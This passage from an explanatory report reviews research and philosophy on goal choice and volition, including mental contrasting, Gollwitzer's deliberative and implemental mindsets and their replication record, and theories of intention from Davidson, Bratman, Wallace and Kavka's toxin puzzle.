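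Earlier summaries of the research were more favourable. *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, by Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, pooled the existing experiments and found medium-sized effects. However, Calderon and colleagues cite a reanalysis that corrected for publication bias and put the effect on abstraction near zero.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, and deliberately left out studies of how people weigh feasibility and desirability. Their result badly weakens the proposed explanation for the students' choices, but leaves open whether other students would choose their assignments the same way. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, is therefore too sweeping when it lists the 1998 paper as having failed to replicate.

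### Sour grapes

Feasibility can also affect how much a person wants something. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as the model for what he called adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they find they cannot have, usually without noticing the reason.

When low feasibility also makes a goal seem less desirable, it counts twice. Suppose Nora has a discouraging trial lesson and halves her estimate of the feasibility of learning Portuguese, from 0.4 to 0.2. The goal's score falls from 3.2 to 1.6. If she then decides that the language is ugly and that her partner's parents probably have little to say, its desirability might fall from 8 to 4 and its score to 0.8. She would feel that she had compared two goals on their merits, even though the same doubt had lowered both the feasibility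 and the desirability of learning Portuguese.

Elster separated adaptive preferences from cases that look similar. The Stoics recommended training oneself to want only what one can get, but a person who does this changes their desires knowingly and by choice. The fox in the fable is also a slightly awkward example, because it seems to change its belief about the grapes rather than its taste for sweet ones. Nora could tell herself that Portuguese would not help her talk to the parents, or she could stop caring about talking to them. Or she may have learned from the lesson that she dislikes studying languages, which would be a good reason to want it less. Making the goal easy again, for example by offering her a patient private tutor, could help show which explanation is right. If her enthusiasm comes straight back, she probably didn't learn much about her tastes from the lesson.

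Low feasibility can also make a goal more desirable. Elster noted that some people want things *because* they cannot have them, and called such preferences counteradaptive. Atkinson's formula includes a mild version of this effect, since the value of success rises as its probability falls. Desirability may therefore rise in some situations and fall in others as a goal becomes less feasible. For example, a climber can prize a summit because it is difficult, then lose interest in it when an injury puts it out of reach.

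### Do people consult feasibility at all?

Expectancy-value theory also assumes that people use their estimates of success. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen argues that they often don't, and that whether they do depends on how they think about a wish. In what she calls mental contrasting, a person first imagines the wish fulfilled and then the obstacle in its way. Imagining only the happy future is "indulging", and thinking only about the obstacles is "dwelling". On her theory, only mental contrasting makes people ask whether they can succeed. Those who expect to succeed then commit themselves strongly, and those who don't expect to succeed let the wish go.

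Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe a 2001 experiment with first-year students of computer programming at a vocational school. The students rated how likely they were to excel in mathematics, then listed benefits of excelling, such as pride or better job prospects, and obstacles, such as feeling lazy. One group then alternated between writing about two of the benefits and two of the obstacles, starting with a benefit. A second group wrote only about benefits, and a third only about obstacles. Two weeks later, teachers reported each student's effort and gave a grade. In the group that wrote about both, students with high expectations had worked hardest and got the best grades, while those with low expectations had worked least and got the worst. In the other two groups, effort and grades were middling regardless of expectations.

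The researchers did not assign the expectations, so the confident students may just have been better at mathematics. Greater ability alone can't explain the result, because it would have produced the same pattern in all three groups. But the result is also a little surprising for that reason, since we would expect confident students to get better grades than unconfident ones whatever they had written about for a few minutes two weeks earlier.

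In *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, Kappes, Singmann and Oettingen (2012) investigated how mental contrasting affects goal pursuit. They asked 97 German students for their most important interpersonal concern, how likely it was to end well, an obstacle (such as "jealous") and a behaviour that would help overcome it (such as "distracting" oneself). Some students then did mental contrasting, some wrote about the obstacle before the happy future, and some wrote about good and bad experiences with a teacher. Afterwards, a computer flashed the obstacle word for a twentieth of a second, and students decided whether the letters that followed formed a word. Quick recognition of the word for the helpful behaviour suggested a strong mental link between it and the obstacle. After mental contrasting, students with high expectations recognised this word faster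 and students with low expectations more slowly. Expectations made no reliable difference in the other groups.

In a second study, the researchers sent students to a measurement three floors down and filmed whether they took the stairs or the lift. Among students who had contrasted becoming fit with conveniences such as the lift, those who expected to get fitter used the stairs more. This link did not appear among students who had thought about the same things in reverse order.

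A team led by Marina Milyavskaya has since repeated the word-recognition study as part of SCORE, a large replication project. FORRT's entry on the study records the 2026 result as a failure. With more than 300 participants, the team found no significant difference at low expectations between mental contrasting and writing about something irrelevant (p = .339). That counts against the claim that contrasting weakens the link when people expect to fail, but the original evidence was already thin. The students' average expectation was 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 (SD = 1.33). Kappes and colleagues estimated the effect at an expectation of 1, about three standard deviations below the average, and very few students can have had expectations that low. Failures like this are common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 published claims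 and confirmed 151 of them.

The failed replication does not test whether mental contrasting changes behaviour. A meta-analysis, *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change*, found a small to moderate benefit over periods of up to three months (g = 0.38), though from only five studies. But that is an average benefit, whereas Oettingen's theory predicts that contrasting helps people who expect to succeed and makes the others give up. It is plausible that people often pursue wishes without checking whether they can fulfil them, but the evidence that a short writing exercise makes commitment follow their expectations is less secure than the early experiments suggested.

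### Can someone intend what they believe is impossible?

An enraged man attacks someone twice his size even though he knows he will lose. In expectancy-value theory, a goal's attraction is the product of its feasibility and desirability, so if his chance of winning is zero, winning should not attract him.

The usual reply is that he wants to express his anger or hurt the other man rather than to win, and he can do both while losing. This is often right. If he walks away with a split lip, pleased to have landed one punch, we have good evidence that landing a punch was his goal. But after any hopeless attempt, we can find something the person did achieve and say that it was the real goal, so we need some other evidence of what he wanted. For example, if he could have expressed his anger just as well by shouting from across the street, it is harder to see why he would choose a fight he expected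 to lose.

He may instead think he has a tiny chance but care enormously about winning. A 1% chance of something worth 500 scores 5, which is more than Nora's marathon scores in the table. Or rage may have stopped him from considering the odds, in which case he weighed nothing and acted without motivation in the psychologists' narrow sense.

Philosophers ask a related question about intention. Even if the man wants to win and fights as hard as he can, it sounds odd to say that he *intends* to win when he is sure that he won't. The entry on intention in the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports wide agreement that intending something requires some belief about one's chances. Few philosophers would say that people who give themselves a one-in-a-million chance in the lottery intend to win it, however much they want to. They intend to buy a ticket, and they hope to win. But this example combines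 poor odds with a lack of control over the draw. A basketball player shooting from the halfway line also has a poor chance, but the shot depends on skill, so it seems less odd to say that the player means to score.

In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler defend the most demanding view of how much belief intention requires. They argue that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do), that one will do it. If a friend asks Nora whether she will run in April, she can say "yes" and give her reasons for running, instead of citing how many beginners drop out. Her belief differs from a forecast because she reaches it by deciding. Critics can object that the drop-out rate is still evidence. If Nora gives herself a 60% chance of finishing, believing outright that she will finish seems rash, but she can surely have the goal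 of finishing.

Donald Davidson's carbon-copy example challenges any strong belief condition. A man presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies at once, but doubts that the tenth will be legible. If all ten come out, he has made them intentionally, although he never believed that he would. A defender of the strong view can reply that he intended only to press as hard as he could and hoped that all ten would be legible. That reply would also turn many ordinary goal intentions into intentions to try, including most people's intention to finish their first marathon.

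Weaker conditions avoid this result. Alfred Mele has proposed that a person who intends to do something need only lack the belief that they probably won't do it. On this view, Nora intends to finish the marathon, and the enraged man doesn't intend to win, though he may well intend to land a punch. He can still try to win without intending to, just as someone who is sure that a door is locked can push it to convince a friend without intending to open it.

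Doubt about oneself is the harder case for the strong view. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler discusses Bratman's example of someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe that she will. In Bratman's version, she is absent-minded and knows that once on her bicycle, she may ride straight home out of habit. The shop is open and easy to reach, and she has decided to go there. She doubts whether she will carry out the decision, so her doubt is about volition. Marušić and Schwenkler could answer that someone who treats whether she will stop as something to predict has not fully made up her mind. But a person who ties a string to the handlebars as a reminder seems to have made up her mind while still doubting that she will stop.

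## Does deciding on a goal change how a person thinks?

If choosing a goal and carrying it out are different processes, people should think differently before and after they choose. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer built this prediction into the Rubicon model. In their terms, a mindset is the way of thinking that suits a stage of goal pursuit, which is unrelated to the "growth mindset" of educational psychology. An undecided person should be in a deliberative mindset, and a person who has decided and is preparing to act should be in an implemental one.

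They worked out the features of each mindset from what the person has to do. While Nora is deciding between the marathon and Portuguese, she will choose better if she weighs the pros and cons impartially, judges her chances accurately, and stays open to all kinds of information, since she doesn't yet know what will matter. Once she has chosen the marathon and is planning her training, reconsidering the choice would only slow her down. If she has doubts anyway, it may help her to see the race as a little more attractive, and her chances as a little better, than they are, because she will then try harder when training gets difficult.

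In *Why We Thought That Action Mind-Sets Affect Illusions of Control*, Gollwitzer traces the idea to an experiment with an unexpected result. He and Heckhausen expected deliberating to take up more mental capacity than planning. They interrupted people who were either choosing between two creativity tests or planning how to do the one they had chosen, and tested their short-term memory for nouns. The deliberators did better than the planners, and better than they themselves had done at the start. A colleague reminded them of the Würzburg school, a group of German psychologists who had found early in the twentieth century that working intensively on a task activates the mental procedures that help with it. On that view, undecided people take in more because anything might turn out to be relevant. Gollwitzer acknowledges that this explanation was post hoc, and says this worry led him to derive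 new predictions from it.

### How experimenters create a mindset

In the standard procedure, people in the deliberative group name a personal problem they have not settled, such as "Should I switch my major?", and list the good and bad consequences of a change, both immediate and long-term. People in the implemental group name a project they have already decided on and want to complete within three months. They list the five most important steps and write down when, where and how they will take each one. This takes about half an hour. Everyone then does a second task that appears to belong to a different study. The second task is essential because people who have just listed the pros and cons of a problem can be expected to keep thinking about them.

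In this procedure, the experimenter randomly assigns people to think and write about something they have already decided or something they have not, and nobody makes a decision during it. The two groups therefore differ in what they have just written about as well as in the stage they have reached.

### Fairy tales and other people's thoughts

Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, used this procedure with male students in Bochum, while a control group looked at photographs of nature. The students then added three sentences to each of three unfinished fairy tales. In one, a widowed king must go to war but knows nobody he can trust with his daughter. In another, a tailor lost in a forest finds a narrow passage through a rock wall. Raters who did not know each student's group counted how often the main character deliberated or asked for advice,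 and how often he acted or planned how to act.

Deliberators wrote an average of 1.00 deliberating episodes across the three tales, the control group 0.71, and planners 0.38. For acting and planning episodes, the averages were 5.81, 6.94 and 7.85, in the same order. Both patterns fit the prediction, but the effects were modest (r = .21 and .29), and the researchers used one-sided tests. With a two-sided test, the result for deliberating episodes would only just be significant. The researchers also didn't explain why they analysed only 87 of the 97 students they recruited.

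Their second experiment came closer to studying the decision itself. Male students in Munich chose between black-and-white and colour cuttings for making a collage. Some saw slides of eight people with dilemmas while they were still deciding, and others saw them after choosing, while they waited for the cuttings. One slide showed an elderly lady wondering whether to invite her grandchildren for the summer. She thought they could help in the garden but might break her good china. She also thought that if she decided to invite them, she would first write to her daughter and then call. Each dilemma came with two thoughts about consequences and two about carrying out a decision, so the students had 16 of each kind to remember.

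Students who had not yet chosen recalled an average of 7.29 thoughts about consequences and 4.88 about carrying out a decision. Those who had chosen recalled 6.11 and 8.17, respectively. A control group with no choice to make recalled about the same number of each. This is better evidence than the fairy-tale experiment, because these students had not spent half an hour listing pros and cons or steps. But the analysis covers only 51 of the 69 participants, again without explanation. Most of the reliable difference was in thoughts about carrying out a decision, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts about consequences they recalled.

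### A light that nobody controlled

People can remember different things and still judge equally well. To find out whether deciding also makes people less realistic, Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney borrowed a task that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had devised to study depression. On each trial, a person chooses whether to press a button and then sees whether a light comes on. Their actual control is the difference between how often the light comes on when they press and when they don't. If it comes on equally often either way, they have no control. People who are not depressed still tend to think they have some control if the light comes on 75% of the time in both cases, but they usually realise they have none if it comes on only 25% of the time.

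In the first of two experiments, published in 1989, some participants tried out two of these devices to find out which worked better for them. Others decided in advance when they would use each device and then tried to turn on the light as often as possible. The deliberators judged their control fairly accurately. The planners also did so when the light came on rarely, but they overestimated their control when it came on often. Gollwitzer was uneasy about this result because the instructions gave the deliberators a reason to be accurate and the planners a reason to be hopeful.

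The second experiment removed that difference. Participants first thought about an unsettled personal problem or planned a personal project, and then everyone received the same instruction to learn how to turn on the light. It came on in 75% of 40 trials whatever they did. The deliberators gave the lowest estimates of their control and the planners the highest. Among the deliberators, those with more important problems judged their control more realistically. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) combined the two experiments when they described this research in a paper on mindsets and risk, but the comparison between frequent and infrequent lights comes from the first, where the instructions could plausibly explain the result instead.

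### Optimism about risk

A flashing light is unfamiliar, so people's judgements about it might be easy to change. Taylor and Gollwitzer's *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* (1995) examined whether a mindset also changes what people believe about their own lives. In the first study, 81 students deliberated or planned, then estimated how likely they and the average student of their sex were to have a car accident, get divorced, become depressed, develop a drinking problem or be mugged. The researchers subtracted each student's total for themselves from their total for the average student, so a higher score meant that the student felt safer compared with the average student.

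Planners scored 9.71 and deliberators 6.00. A group of ordinary students should score about zero, so deliberation did not make students fully realistic. A second study, with 70 students, separated risks people think they can control, such as addiction to prescription drugs, from those they think they can't, such as diabetes. Planners scored 8.26 for controllable risks and 5.03 for uncontrollable ones, while deliberators scored 3.41 and 2.35.

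Planners were also in a much better mood, which might have made them more optimistic. But the difference in perceived risk remained in both studies after Taylor and Gollwitzer adjusted for mood.

The control groups make the results harder to interpret. In the second light experiment, deliberators were significantly more realistic than people who had done neither exercise, while planners were only slightly more prone to illusion. In the risk studies, deliberators scored about the same as the control groups (6.05 in the first study), and only planners clearly differed from them. The theory predicts that deliberation makes people more realistic and planning makes them more optimistic, but each set of experiments clearly supports only one of these effects. The control groups in the risk studies were also separate classes of students who filled in the questionnaires together, so they may have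 differed from the other participants in other respects.

### Asking people to reconsider

Another problem with the standard procedure is that researchers tell people how to think. Taylor and Gollwitzer addressed this in their third study by asking 80 male students in Munich to think in their own way about whether they should do something, or whether they had been right to choose it. Some were undecided, some had decided but not started, and some had started. Afterwards, the students wrote down what they had thought. The table gives the average number of thoughts of each kind.

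| | Undecided | Decided, not started | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Bad consequences | 1.85 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Telling oneself to deliberate well | 2.15 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| When, where and how to act | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Telling oneself to get on with it | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Irrelevant thoughts | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.72 |

Students who had decided thought less about consequences, even when the experimenter asked them to reconsider, and the consequences they did think about were mostly good. Their minds also wandered more often to things like how nice the lecture hall was. The change was already clear among those who had decided but not started, which supports the model's claim that thinking shifts at the decision, not at the first action.

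Part of this has a simpler explanation. People tend to choose projects with more advantages than disadvantages, and to remain undecided when the two are nearly balanced. If Nora now lists five good things about the marathon and one bad thing, she may just be reporting why she chose it. The experimenters did not assign anyone to be decided or undecided, so they could not rule this out. It explains less well why students who had decided told themselves to get moving. The study also gives little support to the idea that undecided people carefully weigh feasibility, since only 6% of all thoughts were about it and the groups did not differ reliably.

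### Effects on attention and behaviour

Gollwitzer also summarises studies of whether mindsets affect what people do. Veronika Brandstätter and Elisabeth Frank found that planners kept trying longer than deliberators at an unsolvable puzzle, but only when a task was desirable but hard, or easy but undesirable. When a task seemed impossible or persisting was pointless, planners gave up sooner. Gollwitzer takes this as evidence that their persistence is flexible. It also suggests that planners can still judge feasibility fairly well when they have to, so there is a limit to how much the implemental mindset can blind them to bad news. David Armor and Shelley Taylor found that planners did better than deliberators in a campus scavenger hunt, apparently because they were more confident.

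Reconsidering a commitment does not always make people realistic. Faby Gagné and John Lydon found that people who deliberated about a decision concerning their romantic relationship rated their partners more highly than people who deliberated about something else. In a second study, only those strongly committed to the relationship reacted this way. The researchers suggested that weighing up the relationship had felt like a threat to it.

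Most research on attention has looked for the openness that the early memory experiment suggested. According to a summary by Ludwig (2024), written with Joseph Sommer, people in a deliberative mindset pay more attention to peripheral and incidental information and search longer before choosing. In one study, auditors in a deliberative mindset were better at combining contradictory information from different parts of an audit and at spotting unreasonable estimates. Unlike adding three sentences to a fairy tale, this task was realistic and demanding, which makes the result useful.

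### How well the findings have held up

Gollwitzer was one of the researchers on all the experiments from 1989 to 1995 described here, and the groups were small by current standards. Achtziger and Gollwitzer acknowledged in their 2018 review that nobody had tested the mindsets the theory assigns to the last two phases, carrying out an action and evaluating its result. The evidence therefore covers only the phases just before and just after the decision.

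Ludwig and Sommer ran a much larger test, which they preregistered by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. After exclusions, 497 participants in the United States did the standard deliberating exercise, the standard planning exercise, or neither, and then judged whether 18 political headlines were true. People usually find a headline more believable when it favours their own party. The researchers expected planning to strengthen this bias, because an implemental mindset should protect existing commitments. They tested two opposite predictions for deliberation, since reasoning might correct a bias or help people defend it.

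Participants showed the expected bias, but neither exercise changed it significantly (p = .432). The control group recognised 62% of true headlines that suited their politics and 42% of those that did not. Planners recognised 59% and 43%, a slightly smaller gap where a larger one was predicted. In an unplanned analysis, deliberators accepted somewhat fewer false headlines, but this effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded political independents. The exercises had worked in that planners reported being more decided and committed than deliberators.

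This test applied the theory to a new area, so its result does not show that the earlier results were wrong. A person can be too optimistic about finishing a marathon without becoming more gullible about politics. But the result counts against the claim that planning makes people generally more biased towards what they already believe. The test was also not fully independent, since Ludwig has published with Achtziger.

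Marlone Henderson and colleagues reported in 2008 that an implemental mindset affects how strongly people hold their attitudes. Attempts to replicate that study are more direct evidence. FORRT's list for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* records two, both of which failed. Its list for *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, which published the persistence and scavenger-hunt studies, includes no attempt to replicate either.

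Gollwitzer classifies mindset effects as a kind of priming, in which one task affects performance on another without the person realising it. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues found 70 close replications of social priming results, only 17% of which produced a significant effect in the original direction. Mindset effects may replicate more often, because writing about an important problem for half an hour is a much stronger intervention than briefly seeing a few words. But the record of similar research gives little reason to accept small, one-sided results from the 1990s without large replications.

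### Different processes or different subject matter?

Even if the original findings are sound, the explanation may simply be that people who have just made plans still have plans on their mind. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller argue that the exercises instead strengthen mental procedures, such as weighing pros and cons or putting steps in order. They point out that the effects on the fairy tales lasted 15 to 30 minutes, whereas bringing a concept to mind usually affects people for seconds or a few minutes. But half an hour of listing things to do could also leave a person inclined to write about characters who act. The recall experiment is harder to explain this way, because the students who remembered more about carrying out decisions had only chosen some cuttings and were waiting for them.

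Misjudging control over a light is even less related to the subject of the exercise, but the exercise could still have made planners feel more powerful without the decision itself having any effect. Planners had just described five things they would bring about by their own efforts, while deliberators had listed consequences that were often outside their control. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking people to plan a project they have not committed themselves to, or somebody else's project. If they also overestimated their control over the light, planning would be enough to explain the illusion. If only committed people did, the decision would matter too.

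A change in mental procedures would not prove that motivation and volition depend on separate mechanisms. An author thinks differently when drafting a chapter than when proofreading it, but nobody concludes that people have a separate faculty for proofreading. A sceptic who believes that people only ever weigh options can also accept most of these findings, because it makes sense to stop comparing a marathon with a language course and start planning once further comparison is unlikely to change the choice. The illusion about the light is harder for the sceptic to explain, because a more accurate view of an unrelated device would not have made anyone's project less attractive. If the illusion depends on having made a commitment, more weighing does not easily explain it.

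## Is deciding anything more than having a strongest desire?

Even if people think differently once they have decided, it is still unclear what mental state a decision produces. On one philosophical view, a person who intends to do something just wants to do it more than anything else and believes that they probably will. Volition would then add nothing to motivation. Nora's commitment to the marathon would simply be her strongest desire, and her winter of training would depend only on whether that desire remained the strongest.

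### Intention as a desire plus a belief

Donald Davidson took a first step towards this view in a 1963 article, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Suppose a man raises his arm with the intention of hailing a taxi. Davidson held that the phrase "with the intention of" redescribes the man's action in terms of his reason, rather than naming a further event or state in his mind. His reason consists of wanting a taxi and believing that raising his arm is a way to get one.

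As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Davidson found by 1978 that this account could not explain intentions about the future. When Nora has just decided on the marathon, there is not yet any action to redescribe.

Robert Audi's 1973 article "Intending" avoids this problem by treating an intention as a combination of a belief and a desire. On Audi's account, as summarised in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002), people intend to do something when they believe they are likely to do it and want to do it more than anything else. In Wayne Davis's later version, they believe that they will do it because their desire will move them to. These accounts use only beliefs and desires, which everyone already agrees people have. They also easily explain why intentions lead to action, because desires do.

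But Nora could meet these conditions in September and still be undecided. She could already prefer the marathon to Portuguese, and expect to act on that desire because she usually does what she most wants. A defender of Audi could reply that if she is hesitating, something such as a wish to avoid a mistake must be holding her back, so running is not yet what she wants most overall. That may be true, but if we call a desire the strongest only once the person has stopped hesitating, we are using the decision to identify the strongest desire, so we cannot also use the desire to explain what a decision is.

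### What intentions do that desires don't

Bratman (1987) developed the main alternative in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He starts from intentions about the future and asks why people form them when they could wait and decide at the last moment. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives two main reasons. People often have too little time to think when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate their own activities and fit them with other people's.

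He illustrates this with his intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules the limousine out without weighing its merits. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he compares their speed, convenience and cost. He still weighs desires in the ordinary way, but his earlier intentions determine which problem he is solving and which options he considers.

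A person can rationally have conflicting desires. In his earlier paper on intention, Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and also want to finish writing a paper, while knowing he can't do both. But he would be irrational if he intended to do both.

Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, using each hand to guide a missile towards a different target. The games are difficult, and the player knows they are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player skilfully hits the first target. Bratman argues that the player hit it intentionally but did not *intend* to hit it. The player treated both targets exactly alike, so a player who intended to hit the first must also have intended to hit the second, and it would be irrational to have both intentions. So people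 can try hard to achieve incompatible things without having incompatible intentions.

The difference is clearest when a person's desires are exactly balanced. Suppose Nora is planning a long run on Sunday. She could go by the river or by the canal, and she likes both routes equally. On Saturday night she picks the river. She stops comparing the routes and starts to work out where her partner should meet her with a bottle of water. When a friend suggests coffee beside the canal at ten, she says she can't make it. On Sunday morning she turns towards the river without thinking about it again.

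Her desires could not have produced these effects by themselves. She wanted to run by the canal just as much, so her desires gave her no more reason to send her partner to the footbridge than to a bench by the canal. The basic contrast in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) is that an intention settles what to do, whereas "desire settles nothing". A person's desire to do something isn't faulty just because they keep reconsidering whether to do it when nothing has changed.

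A defender of the reductive view could say that in picking the river, Nora came to want it slightly more. She does have more reason to go there once her partner is waiting on the footbridge, but her partner is there because she picked the river, so that reason arose after the decision. If the decision were just a tiny extra desire, a little sunshine over the canal on Sunday should be enough to reverse it, and most people would not change their route for that. The defender could add that this desire comes with a tendency to treat the question as closed. That would leave little to argue about, because such a tendency is much of what Bratman means by an intention.

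### How firmly an intention should hold

Even after giving up his early view, Davidson compared an intention about the future to an "interim report" on what seems best given what the person knows at the time. He saw no general reason to stick to the intention if that information changed. Bratman thinks this underestimates the drawbacks of reopening a question.

Suppose Nora hears on Sunday morning that the canal path has a new surface, which makes that route better by, say, 3 units. To reconsider properly, she would have to stand in the cold working out another meeting place and another bus home, a burden of 4 units. If she did reconsider, she would reasonably switch to the canal. But the burden is greater than the gain, so she can also reasonably not reconsider and run by the river. Without Saturday's decision, she would reasonably have chosen the canal.

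Nora can't do this calculation every time either, because it also takes time. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits of reconsidering in some situations and not in others. He calls such a habit reasonable if, in the long run, it does enough to help the person satisfy their rational desires. If Nora's plan was reasonable when she made it, and a reasonable habit keeps her from reconsidering it, it is reasonable for her to carry out the plan.

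Bratman separates intentions from desires but does not give intentions an independent source of value. Intentions benefit people because planning helps them get what they want. This is a modest account of volition, and Lewin might have accepted much of it, since he thought that intentions draw their force from needs.

Alonso thinks intentions by themselves are also less stable than philosophers usually suppose. Someone doodling in a coffee shop for no reason would stop to talk to a pleasant neighbour who walked in, or for almost any other reason. But if an annoying neighbour walks in and the person keeps doodling to avoid him, they may continue even when their spouse asks to leave. The intention lasts longer because the person now has a reason for it. If Alonso is right, Nora persists with the marathon largely because of her reasons for running it, and less because she has decided to. Her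 choice of the river is a better test of whether deciding alone makes an intention stable, and that choice may have been quite fragile before she told her partner about it.

### Can people choose independently of their desires?

In Bratman's theory, intentions have effects that desires lack, but people could still always do what they most want at the time. Mele defends this combination in *Motivation and Intention* (1996). R. Jay Wallace rejects it because he thinks people who always act on their strongest desire are not really in control of what they do.

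Altehenger (2021), in *Deliberative Agency, Self-Control, and the Divided Mind*, explains and then replies to Wallace's argument against the "hydraulic model", in which each desire pushes with a certain strength and the strongest determines what the person does. In this model, a person can still reach a conclusion about what there is most reason to do. But they will act on it only if their strongest desire happens to match it, which Wallace says would be a "fortuitous coincidence". People do not choose their desires, and a desire can stay just as strong after they have decided that it is a bad one to act on.

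The obvious reply is that people have self-control. If Nora judges that she should run but wants more to stay on the sofa, she can imagine how she will feel in April until the desire to run becomes stronger. Wallace compares this to taking a cold shower, since she would be manipulating her own desires and hoping for the right result. He then asks what makes her start imagining April. If the thought just occurs to her, she did not start intentionally. If she brings it to mind on purpose, then according to the model another desire made her do so, and she did not choose that desire either.

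Wallace concludes that people have a capacity for choice that their desires do not determine. He calls it a volitional capacity, although in this report choosing a goal counts as motivation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, decisions on this view are motivational states under a person's immediate control. Someone who gives in to temptation could therefore have chosen differently with exactly the same desires.

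The reviewer, though sympathetic, asks what produces the choice if the person's existing desires and beliefs do not. The natural answer is that the person does, which seems to commit Wallace to "agent causation", the controversial idea that a person can cause something in a way that we can't explain by events or states within them. Wallace does not accept all of these implications. But he still needs to explain why, of two people with the same desires and the same judgement, one goes running and the other stays at home. Saying that one exercised the capacity well and the other badly describes the difference without explaining it.

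Altehenger argues that we can answer Wallace's objection without giving up the hydraulic model. She adopts Chandra Sripada's theory that the mind has two motivational systems, one deliberative and one impulsive. Only desires in the deliberative system can start an act of self-control. Her example is a dieter who judges that it is best to stick to the diet but feels a stronger impulsive desire for a donut. Suppose the desire for the donut has a strength of 7 and the desire to keep to the diet 5. The dieter has two ways to resist:

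- Reappraisal changes the strength of the desires. By thinking of the donut as a lump of fat, the dieter might reduce 7 to 4, and the diet then wins.
- Blocking leaves both strengths as they are but prevents the desire for the donut from leading to action. It is still the strongest desire, but the dieter doesn't act on it.

A desire still starts the self-control, as Wallace said it must, but Altehenger replies that this desire's function is to help people act on their judgements. When it moves the dieter, it enables the dieter's agency instead of undermining it. She gives the same answer about thinking, because the dieter may need self-control to finish weighing the question while the donut is in view.

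This answers the complaint about coincidence well, since a system that normally supports a person's judgements matches them for a reason. But it may not satisfy Wallace's demand for control. Sripada holds that success also depends on how powerful the mechanisms of self-control are, and the dieter did not choose that either. Blocking also changes the hydraulic model considerably. Altehenger argues that the model survives because the strongest *deliberative* desire determines what the person does when self-control succeeds. But if a person can act against their strongest desire overall, then even on her view acting on a decision takes more than having a strongest desire. The evidence she mentions for blocking is that people sometimes feel they are resisting a desire whose pull has not weakened, and such feelings could be misleading.

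### Is the willing itself willed?

Gilbert Ryle raised an older objection to acts of will in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the theory that volitions, which are momentary mental acts of willing, make movements voluntary by causing them. He asked whether a volition is itself voluntary. If it is, the theory requires an earlier volition to have caused it, and another before that, without end. If it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make the movement voluntary. Someone who can't help willing to pull a trigger does not seem to pull it voluntarily. Ryle also thought it suspicious that people never report how many volitions they have performed or how quickly they performed them.

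One answer to the regress is that willing does not need to be willed. A volition could make a movement voluntary and be voluntary by its own nature, just as sugar sweetens tea without having to be sweetened. Carl Ginet, for example, counts the volition as an action. This stops the regress but raises the question of why we need volitions at all. If one kind of action can be voluntary without an earlier act of will, perhaps raising an arm can be too.

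Defenders of volition can point to cases in which someone tries to move but no movement follows. William James described a patient who had no feeling in one arm. If someone held the arm down while the patient's eyes were closed, the patient would try to raise it and, on opening them, be surprised to see that it had not moved. The patient had clearly done something other than raise the arm, and it is tempting to call this willing the movement.

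Another way to stop the regress is to say that actions start from states that are not themselves actions. Nora turns towards the river because she intends to, and having an intention, like having a belief, is not an action. Most philosophers who explain action by its causes say something like this. It answers Ryle but brings back Wallace's worry, because the intention, rather than Nora, may seem to be in control.

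Adams and Mele (1992) argue in *The Intention/Volition Debate* that intention, trying and feedback can together perform the main functions that philosophers have assigned to volitions. Nora's intention represents what she is to do and guides her as she does it. Her trying starts the movement, and feedback from her eyes and legs lets her correct her steps. On this view, James's patient intended to raise the arm and tried to, but lacked the feedback that would have revealed the failure. Trying doesn't start a new regress, because people don't normally have to try to try.

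If Adams and Mele are right, we can do without volitions as a special kind of mental act. Volition in the psychologists' sense, which already includes intending, trying and correcting mistakes, is unaffected. But an argument for separating volition from motivation should then not rest on a moment of willing just before each movement.

### The toxin puzzle

If people could form an intention whenever they liked, they should be able to do it for money. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The billionaire will pay them a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, they *intend* to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have that intention. They do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

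Suppose Nora accepts. She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, so the task seems easy at first. Her first idea is to intend to drink the toxin and then change her mind once she has been paid, but if she is already planning to change her mind, she does not intend to drink it. The billionaire's contract forbids her from giving herself a reason to drink it, for example by signing an agreement to give all her money to a political party she hates if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she can keep telling herself that she will drink the toxin, but she knows that tomorrow afternoon she will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it.

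Kavka concludes that Nora can't form the intention, or at least that it would be extremely difficult. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that people base on reasons for acting. The prize gives Nora a strong reason to have the intention but no reason to carry it out. He compares this to belief, since people can't make themselves believe something just because they're offered money to. In the terms used here, the prize makes the intention desirable but doesn't make its goal any more desirable.

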